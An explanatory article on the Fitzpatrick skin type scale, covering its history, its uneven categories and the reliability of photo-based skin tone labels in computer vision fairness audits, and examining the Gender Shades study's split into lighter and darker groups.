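# The Fitzpatrick skin type scale in fairness audits, and what is lost when it is reduced to lighter and darker groups

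## How the Fitzpatrick scale was built and how it entered fairness audits

The Fitzpatrick scale classifies human skin into six types, numbered I to VI, by how easily it burns and tans in sunlight. Type I skin always burns and never tans, while type VI skin is usually described as never burning. The American dermatologist Thomas B. Fitzpatrick introduced the first version in 1975 to help doctors choose doses of ultraviolet light. Dermatologists still use the scale for that, and also to estimate skin cancer risk and choose laser settings.

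Computer scientists have since used the Fitzpatrick scale to audit computer vision systems, meaning software that interprets images, for whether they make more mistakes on people with darker skin. Many auditors merge the six types into two groups, I to III ("lighter") and IV to VI ("darker"), and report one error rate for each. The information lost by merging depends partly on what each type measures, which is not the same for all six.

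### A questionnaire for psoriasis patients

In the 1970s doctors began to treat psoriasis, a disease that produces scaly patches of skin, with a method known as PUVA. The patient swallows methoxsalen, a drug that makes the skin more sensitive to light, and the doctor then exposes the skin to long-wave ultraviolet light (UVA). Too high a first dose of UVA burns the patient. Sommers, Fargo and colleagues (2019) recount in *Are the Fitzpatrick Skin Phototypes Valid for Cancer Risk Assessment* that some fair-skinned patients had toxic reactions to the light when doctors chose the dose by hair and eye colour alone. Fitzpatrick therefore added a question about how well the patient's skin tolerated the sun.

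The 1975 questionnaire asked white patients how red their skin was 24 hours after 45 to 60 minutes of noon sun in a Boston summer, and how tanned it was after a week. Type I burned and peeled easily and stayed sunburnt for days. Type IV showed no burn at 24 hours and a good tan at seven days, and Fitzpatrick put types II and III in between. These definitions also mentioned looks (pale skin and blue eyes for type I, light brown skin and brown eyes for type IV), but unlike the older method, they included the patient's report of burning and tanning. In *Melanometry for objective evaluation of skin pigmentation in pulse oximetry studies*, Vasudevan, Vogt and colleagues (2024) go further and describe the questionnaire as working without regard to skin colour.

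*Fitzpatrick skin typing* (Sachdeva, 2009) gives a different account of the scale's origin, tracing types I to III to a sunscreen study that Fitzpatrick ran outdoors in Brisbane in 1972, with fair-skinned Australians sitting in the midday sun. The two accounts differ on the place and year, but in both, the early types came from how fair-skinned people reacted to the sun.

According to Sommers and colleagues, nobody tested the questionnaire's validity at the start, and the later evidence they collect is mixed even for white people. When doctors used the types to set doses in psoriasis trials at several centres, only 2% to 3% of patients failed to improve or had to stop. But a study of 790 white students found no significant correlation between skin type and the dose of ultraviolet light that first reddened the skin.

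The scale gained type V (brown) and type VI (black) about a decade later, in 1986 according to Sommers and colleagues. Fitzpatrick's 1988 article is titled *The validity and practicality of sun-reactive skin types I through VI*, so all six types were still nominally about reaction to the sun.

### The six types and their uneven steps

The table's descriptions of how each type burns and tans come from *Skin cancers in skin types IV–VI* (Goon, Banfield and colleagues, 2021). Its colour words are the ones Sommers and colleagues read out to the people they interviewed.

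| Type | Burning | Tanning | Usual description |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I | Always | Never | Very fair |
| II | Usually | Minimally | Fair |
| III | Occasionally | Usually, and evenly | Fair |
| IV | Rarely | Always, and well | Beige or olive |
| V | Very rarely | Very easily | Moderate brown |
| VI | Never | Always | Dark brown or black |

The Fitzpatrick scale's criterion changes between types IV and V. *Clinical and Biological Characterization of Skin Pigmentation Diversity* (Del Bino, Duval and Bernerd, 2018) explains that types I to IV are based on the skin's response to ultraviolet light, whereas types V and VI are based on the skin's natural colour or the person's ethnic origin. Type V covers brown skin of Asian and Latin American origin, and type VI covers dark skin of African origin.

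The Fitzpatrick scale has an order but no unit. Going from type I to II means burning somewhat less often, while going from V to VI mostly means having darker skin, so there is no reason to expect the two steps to be the same size on any measure. Sommers and colleagues' data show how unequal they are in lightness. The team asked 446 women in Philadelphia and San Juan, Puerto Rico, to choose their own type, then measured the skin of the inner upper arm, which gets little sun, with a spectrophotometer (an instrument that records reflected light). Lightness is given as L*, a perceptual scale from 0 (black) to 100 (white).

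| Type | Women | Mean L* | Standard deviation | Drop from the type before |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I | 21 | 68.0 | 2.5 | |
| II | 54 | 65.1 | 6.0 | 2.9 |
| III | 143 | 60.3 | 8.5 | 4.8 |
| IV | 54 | 57.3 | 10.1 | 3.0 |
| V | 36 | 51.1 | 8.6 | 6.2 |
| VI | 138 | 42.8 | 5.8 | 8.3 |

The average drops almost three times as much from type V to VI as from I to II. The averages for types I to III lie within 7.7 points of each other, while those for types IV to VI are spread over 14.5. The drop from III to IV, where auditors usually divide the scale, is one of the two smallest. Those two types differ by 3 points on average, with standard deviations of 8.5 and 10.1, so many women who called themselves type IV must have had lighter skin than many who called themselves type III. The sample is all female and has few people of types I and V, so the exact figures would shift in another population,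 but only a very different population would make the steps even.

### Reaction to sunlight, skin tone and race

People use Fitzpatrick types to stand for at least three different things: the skin's reaction to sunlight, skin tone (how light or dark the skin looks), and race, which is a social category. *Beyond Skin Tone* (Thong, Joniak and Xiang, 2023) reports that Fitzpatrick regarded race as a cultural and political construct, and cites a finding that up to half of dermatologists use his types to describe race and ethnicity anyway.

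Some of the confusion comes from the questionnaires used to assign types. ARPANSA (2022), Australia's radiation protection agency, publishes one that asks about eye colour, natural hair colour, freckles and the colour of unexposed skin, as well as burning and tanning. Each answer scores 0 to 4 points. In questionnaires of this kind, according to Sachdeva, the total determines the type, so two people whose skin reacts to the sun the same way can get different types because one has darker hair.

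Race only partly predicts how a person's skin reacts to the sun. For *Self-Reported Pigmentary Phenotypes and Race are Significant but Incomplete Predictors*, He, McCulloch and colleagues (2014) asked 3,386 people in the United States how their skin reacts to half an hour outside without sunscreen. Every racial group included all six types. Of the 1,021 white respondents, 401 (39%) gave answers that put them in types IV to VI, and of the 556 Black respondents, 61 (11%) gave answers that put them in types I to III. He and colleagues also built a statistical model that predicted a person's type from age, sex and the colour of skin, hair and eyes. Its average error was 0.93 of a type, and adding race reduced this to 0.92.

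The survey has obvious weaknesses, since it recruited largely through social media and no doctor checked the answers. Still, if an auditor took Fitzpatrick's definition literally and sorted the respondents by how their skin reacts to sun, two in five white respondents would be in the "darker" group.

Type is more closely linked to skin tone, but the link is very weak among Black women, where auditors need it most. Skin lightness (L*) accounted for about 60% of the variance in type across all the women whom Sommers and colleagues measured, but only about 5% among the Black women. Part of this drop occurred because 71% of the Black women chose type VI, which left little variance to explain. But that clustering is itself a defect in a measure of skin tone, because the scale does not distinguish among most of the Black women.

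Many Black respondents find that none of the answers fits them. Sommers and colleagues cite a survey of 2,085 Black Californians in which 59% picked "none of the above describes me", and another in which some Black participants said that their skin got darker rather than tanned. The type VI description, "never burns", is also false. Goon and colleagues object that sunburn in darker skin is considerably more common than the phrase implies, and they worry that it leads doctors and patients to ignore skin cancer. In Sommers and colleagues' sample, 4.8% of the Black women reported a red, blistering or painful sunburn within the past year, compared with 35.7% of the white women.

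Clinicians still criticise the scale as a measure of skin colour. In the editorial *Limitations of Fitzpatrick Skin Type as a Proxy for Skin Color*, Garg and McMichael (2026) argue that it misses differences in pigmentation, undertone and the appearance of inflamed skin, and that the problem is worst in types IV to VI, which cover very varied populations. They would keep the scale for estimating response to ultraviolet light and describe colour by other means. The editorial adds no new measurements, but its argument fits the measurements above. Vasudevan and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration cite studies in which doctors mostly assigned non-white patients to types IV to VI based on ethnicity. Where doctors do this, the line between III and IV separates white from non-white patients, regardless of how their skin looks or responds to the sun.

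### What auditors wanted from the scale

An average can hide a failure that falls on a small group. Disaggregated evaluation, which means reporting a system's error rate separately for each group of people, is the standard way to find it. Take a made-up face classifier tested on 1,000 photographs:

- 800 photographs of lighter-skinned people, 16 errors: an error rate of 2%.
- 200 photographs of darker-skinned people, 24 errors: an error rate of 12%.

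The overall error rate is 4% (40 in 1,000), but the gap between the two groups' error rates is 10 percentage points.

A fairness auditor needs a group label on every photograph. Thong and colleagues give two practical reasons against using race: privacy law protects racial and ethnic data, and image collections often lack such labels or contain only somebody's guess. There is also a technical reason to use skin tone instead, which is that it directly affects the pixels a vision system receives. Two people of the same race can differ widely in skin tone, so grouping by race may obscure the differences that cause the errors.

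The Fitzpatrick scale was familiar, short and already ordered from light to dark. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's Gender Shades audit of commercial gender classifiers made it the common choice for fairness audits. Auditors have since used skin tone labels to test other systems, including ones that caption images, detect people and spot deepfakes.

The label changed its meaning on the way. Fitzpatrick asked patients about their skin. Many doctors later skipped the question and judged by eye, and auditors usually have an annotator do the same with a photograph. An annotator can't see how a face would burn. What ends up in the dataset is an estimate of skin tone, written in the numerals of a sun-reaction scale, and Vasudevan and colleagues note that the six types have no established colour palette for the annotator to match against. (How accurate such estimates are is a separate matter from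 what they mean.)

Dermatologists already used the cut between types III and IV that auditors use to split the scale into two groups. Sachdeva's review repeatedly contrasts types I to III, which redden at lower doses of ultraviolet light, with types IV to VI, which have a higher risk of blisters, scars and discoloration after laser hair removal. *Assessing Implicit Bias in Dermatology* (2023), a survey of 220 dermatologists, defines patients with "skin of color" as types IV to VI. The division makes some sense for lasers, because pigment in the outer skin absorbs the laser's energy, but that gives no reason to expect an image classifier's errors to jump between types III and IV.

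### Lightness, typology angle and hue angle

Researchers who distrust the six types usually measure colour instead, and three of their measures recur in the audit literature. All three come from CIELAB, a colour space that the International Commission on Illumination set up in 1976 to match human vision. It describes any colour with three numbers. L* is the lightness used above, a* runs from green (negative) to red (positive), and b* runs from blue (negative) to yellow (positive).

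The individual typology angle, or ITA, combines lightness and yellowness into one figure in degrees:

ITA = arctan((L* − 50) / b*) × 180/π

ITA can be pictured as an angle on a graph with yellowness (b*) on the horizontal axis and lightness (L*) on the vertical axis. It is the angle between the horizontal and a line from the point where b* is 0 and L* is 50 to the point for a person's skin. The angle is positive if the skin's L* is above 50 and negative if it is below. Del Bino and colleagues, who work at the cosmetics company L'Oréal, give the usual classes: very light above 55°, light from 41° to 55°, intermediate from 28° to 41°, tan from 10° to 28°, brown from −30° to 10°, and dark below −30°.

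The ITA classification has six classes and the Fitzpatrick scale has six types, so the two are easy to confuse. Fitzpatrick published his types in 1975, a year before CIELAB existed, and the ITA classification dates from 1991. Some fairness papers nonetheless say that Fitzpatrick types are "derived from" ITA. They are describing a later conversion, in which a program computes ITA from the pixels and looks up a type. Thong and colleagues report a version that counts angles above 28° as types I to III and the rest as types IV to VI, and they warn that the results correlate poorly with experts' labels.

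In Sommers and colleagues' data, the type III women had a mean L* of 60.3 and a mean b* of 19.1, which give an ITA of 28.3°. This is so close to the 28° boundary that the conversion would put a large share of type III women in the "darker" group. Origin-based labels make the opposite error, classing lighter skin as a darker type. Del Bino and colleagues found that people in Japan and China, whom the Fitzpatrick scheme assigns to type V, had light or intermediate skin by ITA. White people in France, Russia and the United States ranged from light to tan.

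ITA's inventors developed it on white skin, as Fitzpatrick did his types, and it does not measure redness. When a program computes ITA from a photograph, the result also depends on the lighting and the camera. Thong and colleagues call this result apparent skin colour, to distinguish it from the colour an instrument measures on the skin itself. Apparent colour is arguably the right target for an audit, since the system being tested receives only the photograph.

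The hue angle, arctan(b*/a*), shows where a colour lies between red (0°) and yellow (90°), regardless of how light it is. Two people with the same L* can look different because one has redder skin and the other yellower. Thong and colleagues note that with age, Asian skin tends to grow darker and yellower, while white skin tends to grow darker and redder. Fitzpatrick type captures almost none of this variation in hue. When calculated from the averages in Sommers and colleagues' sample, ITA falls from about 50° for type I to about −20° for type VI, while the hue angle stays between 63° and 68°.

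## How reliable skin type labels are when they come from photographs

Auditors get most of their Fitzpatrick types from a person who looks at a photograph or a program that analyses its pixels. Groh, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Transparency in Dermatology Image Datasets with Skin Tone Annotations*, call such a label an "estimated" Fitzpatrick type, to distinguish it from the "clinical" type that a doctor records in person. Labellers may disagree about the same photograph, or agree and still be wrong about the person's skin. Most studies check only for disagreement, because checking a label against the person's skin requires the person to be present and an instrument to measure it.

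Many papers that use such labels do not check how reliable they are. In *Skin Deep*, Barrett, Chen and Zhang (2023) reviewed 50 computer vision papers from 2017 to 2022 that labelled skin tone. Only nine described the labelling in detail, analysed its uncertainty and reported the mix of skin tones in the dataset. Of the other 41, 34 had no analysis of uncertainty, eight did not name the scale and seven did not make clear who the labellers were.

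### Self-report and doctors' ratings

Self-reported skin types are only moderately stable, even when no photograph is involved. *Validity of a Self-Assessment Skin Tone Palette Compared to a Colorimeter* (Martin, Zaman and colleagues, 2023) cites reliability studies of white people, the population Fitzpatrick wrote the questions for, in which kappa for skin type ranged from 0.53 to 0.79. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect), and this range is fair to good. In the paper's own survey, where only about half the participants were white, the respondents who reported "no tan" had the most melanin in their forearms on average, probably because both very fair people who cannot tan and dark-skinned people who do not try to tan gave this answer.

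People do better when they match their skin to a colour. Martin and colleagues asked 188 people in Tucson, Arizona, to pick the closest of nine shades on a card, then measured their skin with a colorimeter, a handheld device that lights a small patch of skin and records the colour. The correlation between the chosen shade and measured melanin was 0.81 for the inner arm and 0.77 for the forearm. But only 4% of the participants were African American, and 1.6% chose one of the three darkest shades, so this is evidence about light and medium skin.

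The most direct test of self-reported type against measured skin comes from the Maryland Test Facility, a biometrics laboratory affiliated with the US Department of Homeland Security. *Reliability and Validity of Image-Based and Self-Reported Skin Phenotype Metrics* (Howard, Sirotin and colleagues, 2021) compared the two in 345 volunteers, 181 Black and 164 white. The volunteers picked one of six descriptions of burning and tanning, and the researchers measured the lightness of their cheeks with a colorimeter. Type and lightness had a rank correlation of 0.51 across all the volunteers, but only 0.23 within each racial group. Type alone explained 48% of the variance in lightness, race alone 72%, and the two together 77%.

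Race, recorded as Black or white, therefore predicted skin lightness better than the six-type Fitzpatrick scale. The low correlation within each racial group fits the weak link that Sommers and colleagues found among Black women. However, the comparison favors race because every volunteer was either Black or white, and the two groups' measured lightness hardly overlapped. Race would probably predict lightness less well in a sample that included South Asian or Latin American people.

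Doctors' ratings are not clearly better. Groh and colleagues cite a study in which a dermatologist's assessment of skin type was more reliable than the patients' own. Howard and colleagues cite other studies in which doctors' ratings correlated with race, while the link between race and self-reported type varied from study to study. These findings are compatible, because a doctor who rates partly by race can still rate consistently.

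### The same face under different cameras

Howard and colleagues also had photographs of the same volunteers, taken by many devices over one to five years in one building with standard office lighting. A program averaged the lightness (L*) of the facial skin in each picture. The lightest and darkest pictures of the same person differed by an average of 38 points for Black volunteers and 39 for white volunteers. The two groups' averages differed by 13 points.

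Skin lightness measured from photographs matched colorimeter readings more closely when the photography was better controlled, and the camera mattered more than the date. The correlation was only 0.45 for pictures from an uncontrolled mix of devices and dates. Using pictures from a single day and removing each camera's average bias raised it to 0.78. With one camera, and a grey background to correct for exposure, it reached 0.92.

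The team had presented the work at a conference of the US standards agency NIST in October 2020, and wrote in the slides, *Revisiting the Fitzpatrick Scale and Face Photo-based Estimates of Skin Phenotypes* (Howard, Sirotin and colleagues, 2020), that "the error on the measurement is larger than the measurement". The 2021 paper adds a simulation of how such error affects an analysis. The team generated face recognition scores that depended on skin lightness, age and gender but not on race, then used a standard statistical procedure to choose which factors mattered. With lightness taken from the colorimeter readings, the procedure picked lightness in 97% of 1,000 runs and race in 17%. With lightness taken from the uncontrolled photographs, it picked lightness in 29% and race in almost all.

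Howard and colleagues conclude that nobody should use Fitzpatrick type to evaluate computer vision, and that a number assigned from a photograph is not a Fitzpatrick type. The second conclusion follows from the scale's definition. The first relies partly on lightness figures that a program produced from photographs. This leaves a gap in the argument, because human labellers produce most audit labels, and a person can see that a face is in shadow and allow for it. Howard and colleagues say in their slides only that uncontrolled colour is "likely" to mislead people too.

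Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues (2023), in *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness*, found evidence that people allow for lighting when they label skin tone. The team, mostly at Google, had 19 people photographed in good and bad light, and the sociologist Ellis Monk labelled each person on his own ten-shade Monk Skin Tone scale. Trained crowd workers then labelled the pictures. Their median label was on average 0.78 of a step from Monk's, in good light and in bad. The sample is small and the scale is not Fitzpatrick's, but the result suggests that lighting affects human labels less than it affects pixel averages.

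### Exact agreement and agreement within one step

Groh and colleagues ran the most complete comparison of ways to assign Fitzpatrick types from photographs. Three board-certified dermatologists labelled 320 textbook photographs of skin conditions. Two labelling companies, Scale AI and Centaur Labs, had crowds of workers label the same photographs. A program computed the individual typology angle (ITA) from the healthy skin in each photograph and converted it to a type, using boundaries chosen to best match the dermatologists' labels.

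| Labels compared | Same type | Within one type |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two dermatologists | 50–55% | 92–94% |
| Scale AI crowd and a dermatologist | 48–58% | 91–94% |
| Centaur Labs crowd and a dermatologist | 38–43% | 79–88% |
| ITA conversion and a dermatologist | 27–40% | 69–76% |

Two specialists looking at the same picture chose the same type only about half the time. Researchers usually defend the labels by citing how often they agree to within one type. Schumann and colleagues, for example, accept errors of up to one step, and they cite Groh (2021), *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks Trained on Clinical Images in Dermatology*, in which crowd labels fell within one type of a dermatologist's on 71% to 85% of images.

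Agreement within one step is a lenient test on a six-point scale. The first dermatologist put about three quarters of the textbook pictures in types II to IV, so labelling every picture type III would have agreed with that dermatologist within one step about as often. The ITA conversion did so for 70% of the pictures.

Correlations can also make the labels look more reliable than they are. The Centaur Labs crowd's labels had a correlation of 0.88 with the first dermatologist's, slightly higher than the correlations between dermatologists (0.84 to 0.86), but they matched that dermatologist's type on only 40% of images. A labeller who always answered one type too dark would correlate almost perfectly. ITA did badly even on this measure, with correlations of 0.52 to 0.57.

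For an audit with two groups, what matters is how many disagreements cross the cut between III and IV. Groh and colleagues print the full cross-tabulation for two of the dermatologists, who both gave a type to 311 pictures:

- They disagreed on the type of 149 pictures (48%).
- In 135 of those cases (43% of all pictures) they were exactly one step apart.
- Only 24 of the one-step disagreements were between III and IV. With 12 larger disagreements, 36 pictures (12%) changed group.

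Merging therefore removes about three quarters of the disagreement between these two dermatologists, which is an argument for merging. The remaining disagreement affects a larger share of the darker group, because that group is smaller. Of the 122 pictures that the second dermatologist put in types IV to VI, the first put 27 (22%) in types I to III.

The same pattern appears on a larger scale in Fitzpatrick 17k, a public collection of 16,577 pictures of skin conditions that both companies labelled. Both gave a type to 15,230 of the pictures, choosing the same type for 48% of these and coming within one step for 91%. (Groh and colleagues' figure, 85%, also counts pictures that a company marked "not applicable".) But they put 2,114 of the 15,230 pictures, or 14%, on opposite sides of the cut. The darker group has 4,788 pictures under Scale AI's labels and 3,750 under Centaur Labs'. A third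 of Scale AI's darker group would be "lighter" under Centaur Labs' labels, so the choice of company alone can change which pictures are in the group and the error rate an auditor reports for it.

The textbook test also had far more labels per picture than a normal dataset, with at least 378 from Scale AI compared with typically four in Fitzpatrick 17k. When Groh and colleagues drew small random samples from Scale AI's textbook labels, the correlation between the crowd's average and the first dermatologist's labels was 0.74 with three labels per picture and 0.84 with twelve. It levelled off near 0.88 with more labels.

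Some pictures are hard for both dermatologists and crowds to label. The two companies' labels differed by more than one type on 9% of the pictures in Fitzpatrick 17k. On 70 pictures where they differed this much, the dermatologists' correlations with each other dropped to between 0.59 and 0.66, and the crowds' correlations with the dermatologists dropped to between 0.32 and 0.63. Groh and colleagues suggest sending such pictures to experts, which would help but evidently would not remove the disagreement.

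### Which way the errors lean

Some labellers tend to choose darker types than others. Where the two dermatologists disagreed, the second chose the darker type 103 times and the lighter type 46 times. The second also labelled 30 pictures as type VI, while the first labelled 13. When the Scale AI and Centaur Labs crowds put a picture on opposite sides of the line between lighter and darker groups, Scale AI's label was the darker one in 1,576 cases and Centaur Labs' in 538. Nobody measured the skin in these photographs, so we can't tell which labeller was closer to the truth.

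Labels made from photographs are mostly no less reliable for darker types, although self-report works worse for darker-skinned people. Scale AI agreed with 64% of Centaur Labs' type VI labels, and Centaur Labs agreed with 56% of Scale AI's, compared with 48% agreement overall. The two dermatologists' labels are inconclusive, partly because so few pictures were type VI. Higher agreement on type VI is only weak evidence that the scale works well, however, because the type covers such a wide range of dark skin.

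### Who labels, and what they are shown

Barrett and colleagues tested whether the design of the task changes the labels. They recruited 165 people in the United States, 78% of them white, and showed each one six pictures, either portraits with visible faces or close-ups of skin conditions. Some saw the six Fitzpatrick colours and others the ten Monk colours, ordered from light to dark or from dark to light. The annotators marked a lower and an upper limit on a continuous scale instead of picking a single type, so the researchers could measure both how much people disagreed and how unsure each person was.

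Only the kind of picture affected agreement between annotators, who agreed more on portraits than on skin close-ups. Annotators generally marked narrower ranges, indicating less uncertainty, when the scale ran from dark to light. Barrett and colleagues think this less familiar order may have made people more careful, or may have suited the tool, in which annotators marked the lower limit first. The choice between Fitzpatrick and Monk colours did not affect agreement, and it affected uncertainty only in combination with the kind of picture. Annotators' own skin tone had no significant effect, but few of them had dark skin, so an effect would have been hard to detect.

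The experiment used 23 pictures, which is enough to detect that such effects exist but not to estimate their size with much confidence. The result on portraits still matters because most audits use faces. A face gives annotators more information, including clues to race, and Barrett and colleagues warn that annotators may use those clues. If they do, their agreement on skin type in portraits partly reflects agreement about race.

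Schumann and colleagues studied whether labels vary with where annotators live, first comparing five professional photographers in India with five in the United States. The photographers in India gave one person, whom Monk had placed at shade 6, labels from 3 to 5, while those in the United States gave labels from 5 to 7. This case is weak evidence of a regional difference, because only three of 36 such comparisons were statistically significant and chance alone would produce about two.

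The larger study is more convincing. Crowd workers in India, the Philippines, Brazil, Hungary and Ghana labelled all 1,515 photographs of the 19 people, with five workers per region for each picture. Workers within a region agreed closely, but labels differed systematically between regions. The team found regional differences again when workers labelled 86,809 faces from Open Images, a large collection of ordinary photographs. The median label across all regions was within one step of Monk's for 18 of the 19 people, and one step on a ten-shade scale is a smaller error than one Fitzpatrick type. Schumann and colleagues recommend ten annotators per picture, two from each of five regions, instead of the usual three.

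Experts may not all be judging the same thing. In a pilot, Schumann and colleagues found that photographers judged the visible skin and corrected for the light, while dermatologists were more likely to try to infer the tone of skin that clothes had kept from the sun. That is sensible in a clinic, but a vision system has no image of the covered skin.

### Computing a type from the pixels

ITA is calculated with a formula, so it seems to avoid problems such as annotators' regional differences and fatigue. Alipour, Burke and Courtney (2026), in *Limitations of ITA for Skin Type Estimation Under Uncontrolled Imaging Conditions*, tested it on PAD-UFES-20, a collection of skin lesion photographs in which dermatologists assigned Fitzpatrick types to some of the patients. They cut out 920 patches of healthy skin by hand, computed each patch's ITA and assigned a type using the standard boundaries.

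The computed type matched the dermatologist's for 22.9% of patches. Calling every patch type II would have been right for 51.3%.

| Dermatologist's type | Patches | Mean ITA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| I | 110 | 49.0° |
| II | 472 | 44.9° |
| III | 277 | 42.9° |
| IV | 46 | 43.9° |
| V | 12 | 30.9° |
| VI | 3 | −19.2° |

The average ITAs for types I to IV lie within about six degrees of each other, and type IV comes out slightly lighter than type III. Lighting explains much of the failure. A type I patch in shadow had an ITA of −7°, which would be classified as type V, and a type V patch under bright light or flash had an ITA of 59°, which would be classified as type I. Using only two groups would not fix this. The conversion that Thong and colleagues describe counts everything above 28° as lighter, so the average patches for both type IV and type V would fall in the lighter group.

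Alipour and colleagues also argue that ITA is less stable on darker skin, citing the wide confidence intervals for types V and VI. Their numbers don't support this. The intervals imply a similar standard deviation, roughly 25 to 29 degrees, for each of types I to V, so the type V interval is wide because there are only 12 patches. All three type VI patches must come from the same photograph, because PAD-UFES-20 contains only one of that type. The physical argument is still reasonable, since dark skin reflects less light and a shadow may shift its ITA further, but it can't be tested with this dataset. Part of the mismatch between ITA and dermatologists' labels also comes from the labels, which can reflect how a patient burns as well as the colour of the skin.

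Schumann and colleagues had a similar failure with a simpler method, which averages the skin pixels and picks the nearest Monk shade. The software for finding skin included background and missed parts of faces, especially dark faces. Cropping the skin by hand did not fix the labels.

A newer approach trains a neural network on photographs paired with measurements of the skin's color. *Colorimeter-Supervised Skin Tone Estimation from Dermatoscopic Images for Fairness Auditing* (2026) does this with close-up images from Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. The images come with Fitzpatrick types that experts assigned in person, types that a crowd assigned from the pictures, and three colorimeter readings per site. Researchers can therefore test the labels against measurements of the skin itself, which Groh and colleagues could not do.

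### The case for rating by eye

Some researchers accept most of these criticisms but still defend visual rating. Brinnae Bent and colleagues at Duke University tested whether wearable heart rate sensors, which shine light into the wrist, are less accurate on darker skin. Critics objected to their use of the Fitzpatrick scale and proposed measuring skin with an instrument instead. In *Reply* (Bent, Enache and colleagues, 2021), Bent's team agrees that the scale is imperfect but argues that rating by eye still has some value, citing several studies in which visual ratings correlated with instrument readings.

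Their condition is that researchers treat the types as ordinal, meaning ranked but not evenly spaced, which rules out averaging them. Merging neighbouring types keeps the order intact, so treating the types as ordinal allows the two-group split but gives no reason to adopt it.

Bent and colleagues point out that instruments cost money, and that requiring them might mean fewer studies look at skin tone at all. Instruments can also fail. The team's handheld spectrophotometer found no significant difference between participants of type I and type VI, whom anyone could tell apart by looking. Their visual ratings correlated at 0.98 with ratings on the von Luschan scale, an older chart of 36 skin colours. The same person made both ratings of the same wrist, so the correlation shows only that one careful rater can be consistent. Groh and colleagues' study shows how far two careful dermatologists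 can differ.

According to the reply, good visual rating requires a single trained technician to make every rating, using one printed palette under constant lighting. Bent and colleagues met these requirements by holding the palette against each participant's wrist in the same room. An auditor can train labellers and give them all the same palette, but cannot control the light in photographs that other people took.

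## The Gender Shades audit and its reasons for using two groups

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender. They could not control the light in other people's photographs, so they chose official portraits of members of parliament, most of whom had posed in steady light with a neutral or smiling face. They gave each portrait one of the six Fitzpatrick types, then merged the types into two groups and reported their main results for those groups.

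The project began when Joy Buolamwini, who is Black, was a graduate student at MIT building an art installation that people controlled by moving their heads. According to MIT News' *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems*, the face tracker was so unreliable on darker-skinned users that a lighter-skinned team member had to demonstrate it. Buolamwini then sent photographs of herself to commercial programs. Several found no face in some of the pictures, and when they found one, they consistently got her gender wrong.

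### A benchmark of 1,270 parliamentarians

Existing test sets had too few darker-skinned people to show whether such failures were common. Buolamwini and Gebru labelled the people in two of them by skin type. In IJB-A, a US government benchmark for face recognition, 79.6% of the 500 people were of types I to III. In Adience, a gender classification benchmark made from Flickr photographs, 86.2% of the 2,194 people were. Only 22 people in IJB-A (4.4%) were darker-skinned women.

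The two researchers built their own test set, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, from the websites of six national parliaments. They chose countries that ranked high for the share of women in parliament, three in Africa for darker skin and three in the Nordic region for lighter skin.

| Parliament | People | Women | Types IV to VI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| South Africa | 437 | 41.4% | 79.2% |
| Senegal | 149 | 43.0% | 100% |
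| Rwanda | 75 | 60.0% | 100% |
| Sweden | 349 | 46.7% | 4.9% |
| Finland | 197 | 42.6% | 1.0% |
| Iceland | 63 | 47.6% | 0% |
| All | 1,270 | 44.6% | 46.4% |

Three annotators, including the two authors, labelled gender and skin type, and a board-certified surgical dermatologist then provided the definitive skin types. Because only one expert's labels counted, the study does not show how often a second expert would have disagreed. Portraits of Senegalese and Icelandic politicians are probably easier to sort, though, than the pictures of skin conditions that Groh and colleagues used.

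Buolamwini and Gebru preferred skin type to race partly because racial categories differ between countries and change over time. They also had reason to expect trouble with darker skin, because camera makers tend to choose default settings that expose lighter skin better.

In April and May 2017, "Gender Shades" tested the gender classifiers of Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a Chinese computer vision company, on the portraits. It included Face++ because earlier research had found that face recognition systems developed in Western and Asian countries tend to do better on their own populations. All three classifiers returned only "male" or "female", and none of the companies had published accuracy figures for its classifier on existing benchmarks.

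### Error rates with two groups and with four

Every system made more errors on darker people than on lighter people.

| System | Everyone | Darker (IV–VI) | Lighter (I–III) | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 12.9% | 0.7% | 12.2 points |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 16.5% | 4.7% | 11.8 points |
| IBM | 12.1% | 22.4% | 3.2% | 19.2 points |

Dividing each group again by gender gives four intersectional groups, and most of the errors turn out to fall on one of them.

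| System | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

IBM and Face++ misclassified about one in three darker women. The highest error rate for lighter men was 0.8%, or three people out of 385. Darker women made up 21.3% of the benchmark but accounted for 61.0% to 72.4% of each system's errors. IBM's classifier also returned confidence scores, which were near 1 for lighter people but ranged from about 0.75 to 1 for darker women.

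The Face++ results show how misleading a merged error rate can be. Among women, the error rate was 28.5 points higher for darker people than for lighter people, but among men there was no gap. Combining men and women gives a gap of 11.8 points, which suggests a problem with dark skin in general. Buolamwini and Gebru make this argument about gender and skin type. It also applies to the individual skin types within each group, because an average for types IV to VI can hide very different error rates.

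Buolamwini and Gebru define the error rate in the tables above as one minus the "positive predictive value", which normally means the share of a system's "female" answers that are correct. They apparently swapped the names of two measures, because Microsoft's 10.7% error rate for women is consistent with its other results only if it is the share of women whom the system classified as men. *22.2 Are positive predictive values (PPV) a good criterion?*, part of a statistics book's chapter on the study, calculates the share of wrong answers among each system's "male" and "female" answers. Those rates are mostly higher for "male" answers, because the systems classified many women as men. The figures in the tables are more useful for an audit, since they give the chance that a person in each group gets the wrong label.

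### Why the six types became two

Buolamwini and Gebru say they merged the types "to account for potential off-by-one errors". They estimated each person's type from a picture, without the spectrophotometer and questionnaire a proper assessment would use, so they could easily have labeled a person of type V as VI. That mistake no longer matters when both types are in the same group.

A person of type III who is mislabeled as type IV still ends up in the wrong group after the types are merged. The choice of countries reduces this problem. Buolamwini and Gebru say they deliberately chose countries whose majority populations lie at opposite ends of the scale, to make the division between lighter and darker more distinct. This worked fairly well, since only about 17% of the people were type III or IV in an earlier set of labels for the same benchmark.

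The two reasons support each other only in a dataset built this way. An auditor who collects ordinary photographs in Brazil or India will find many people near the boundary between lighter and darker, so many more people will end up in the wrong group. Citing Gender Shades does not by itself justify the two-group split in a dataset that was sampled differently.

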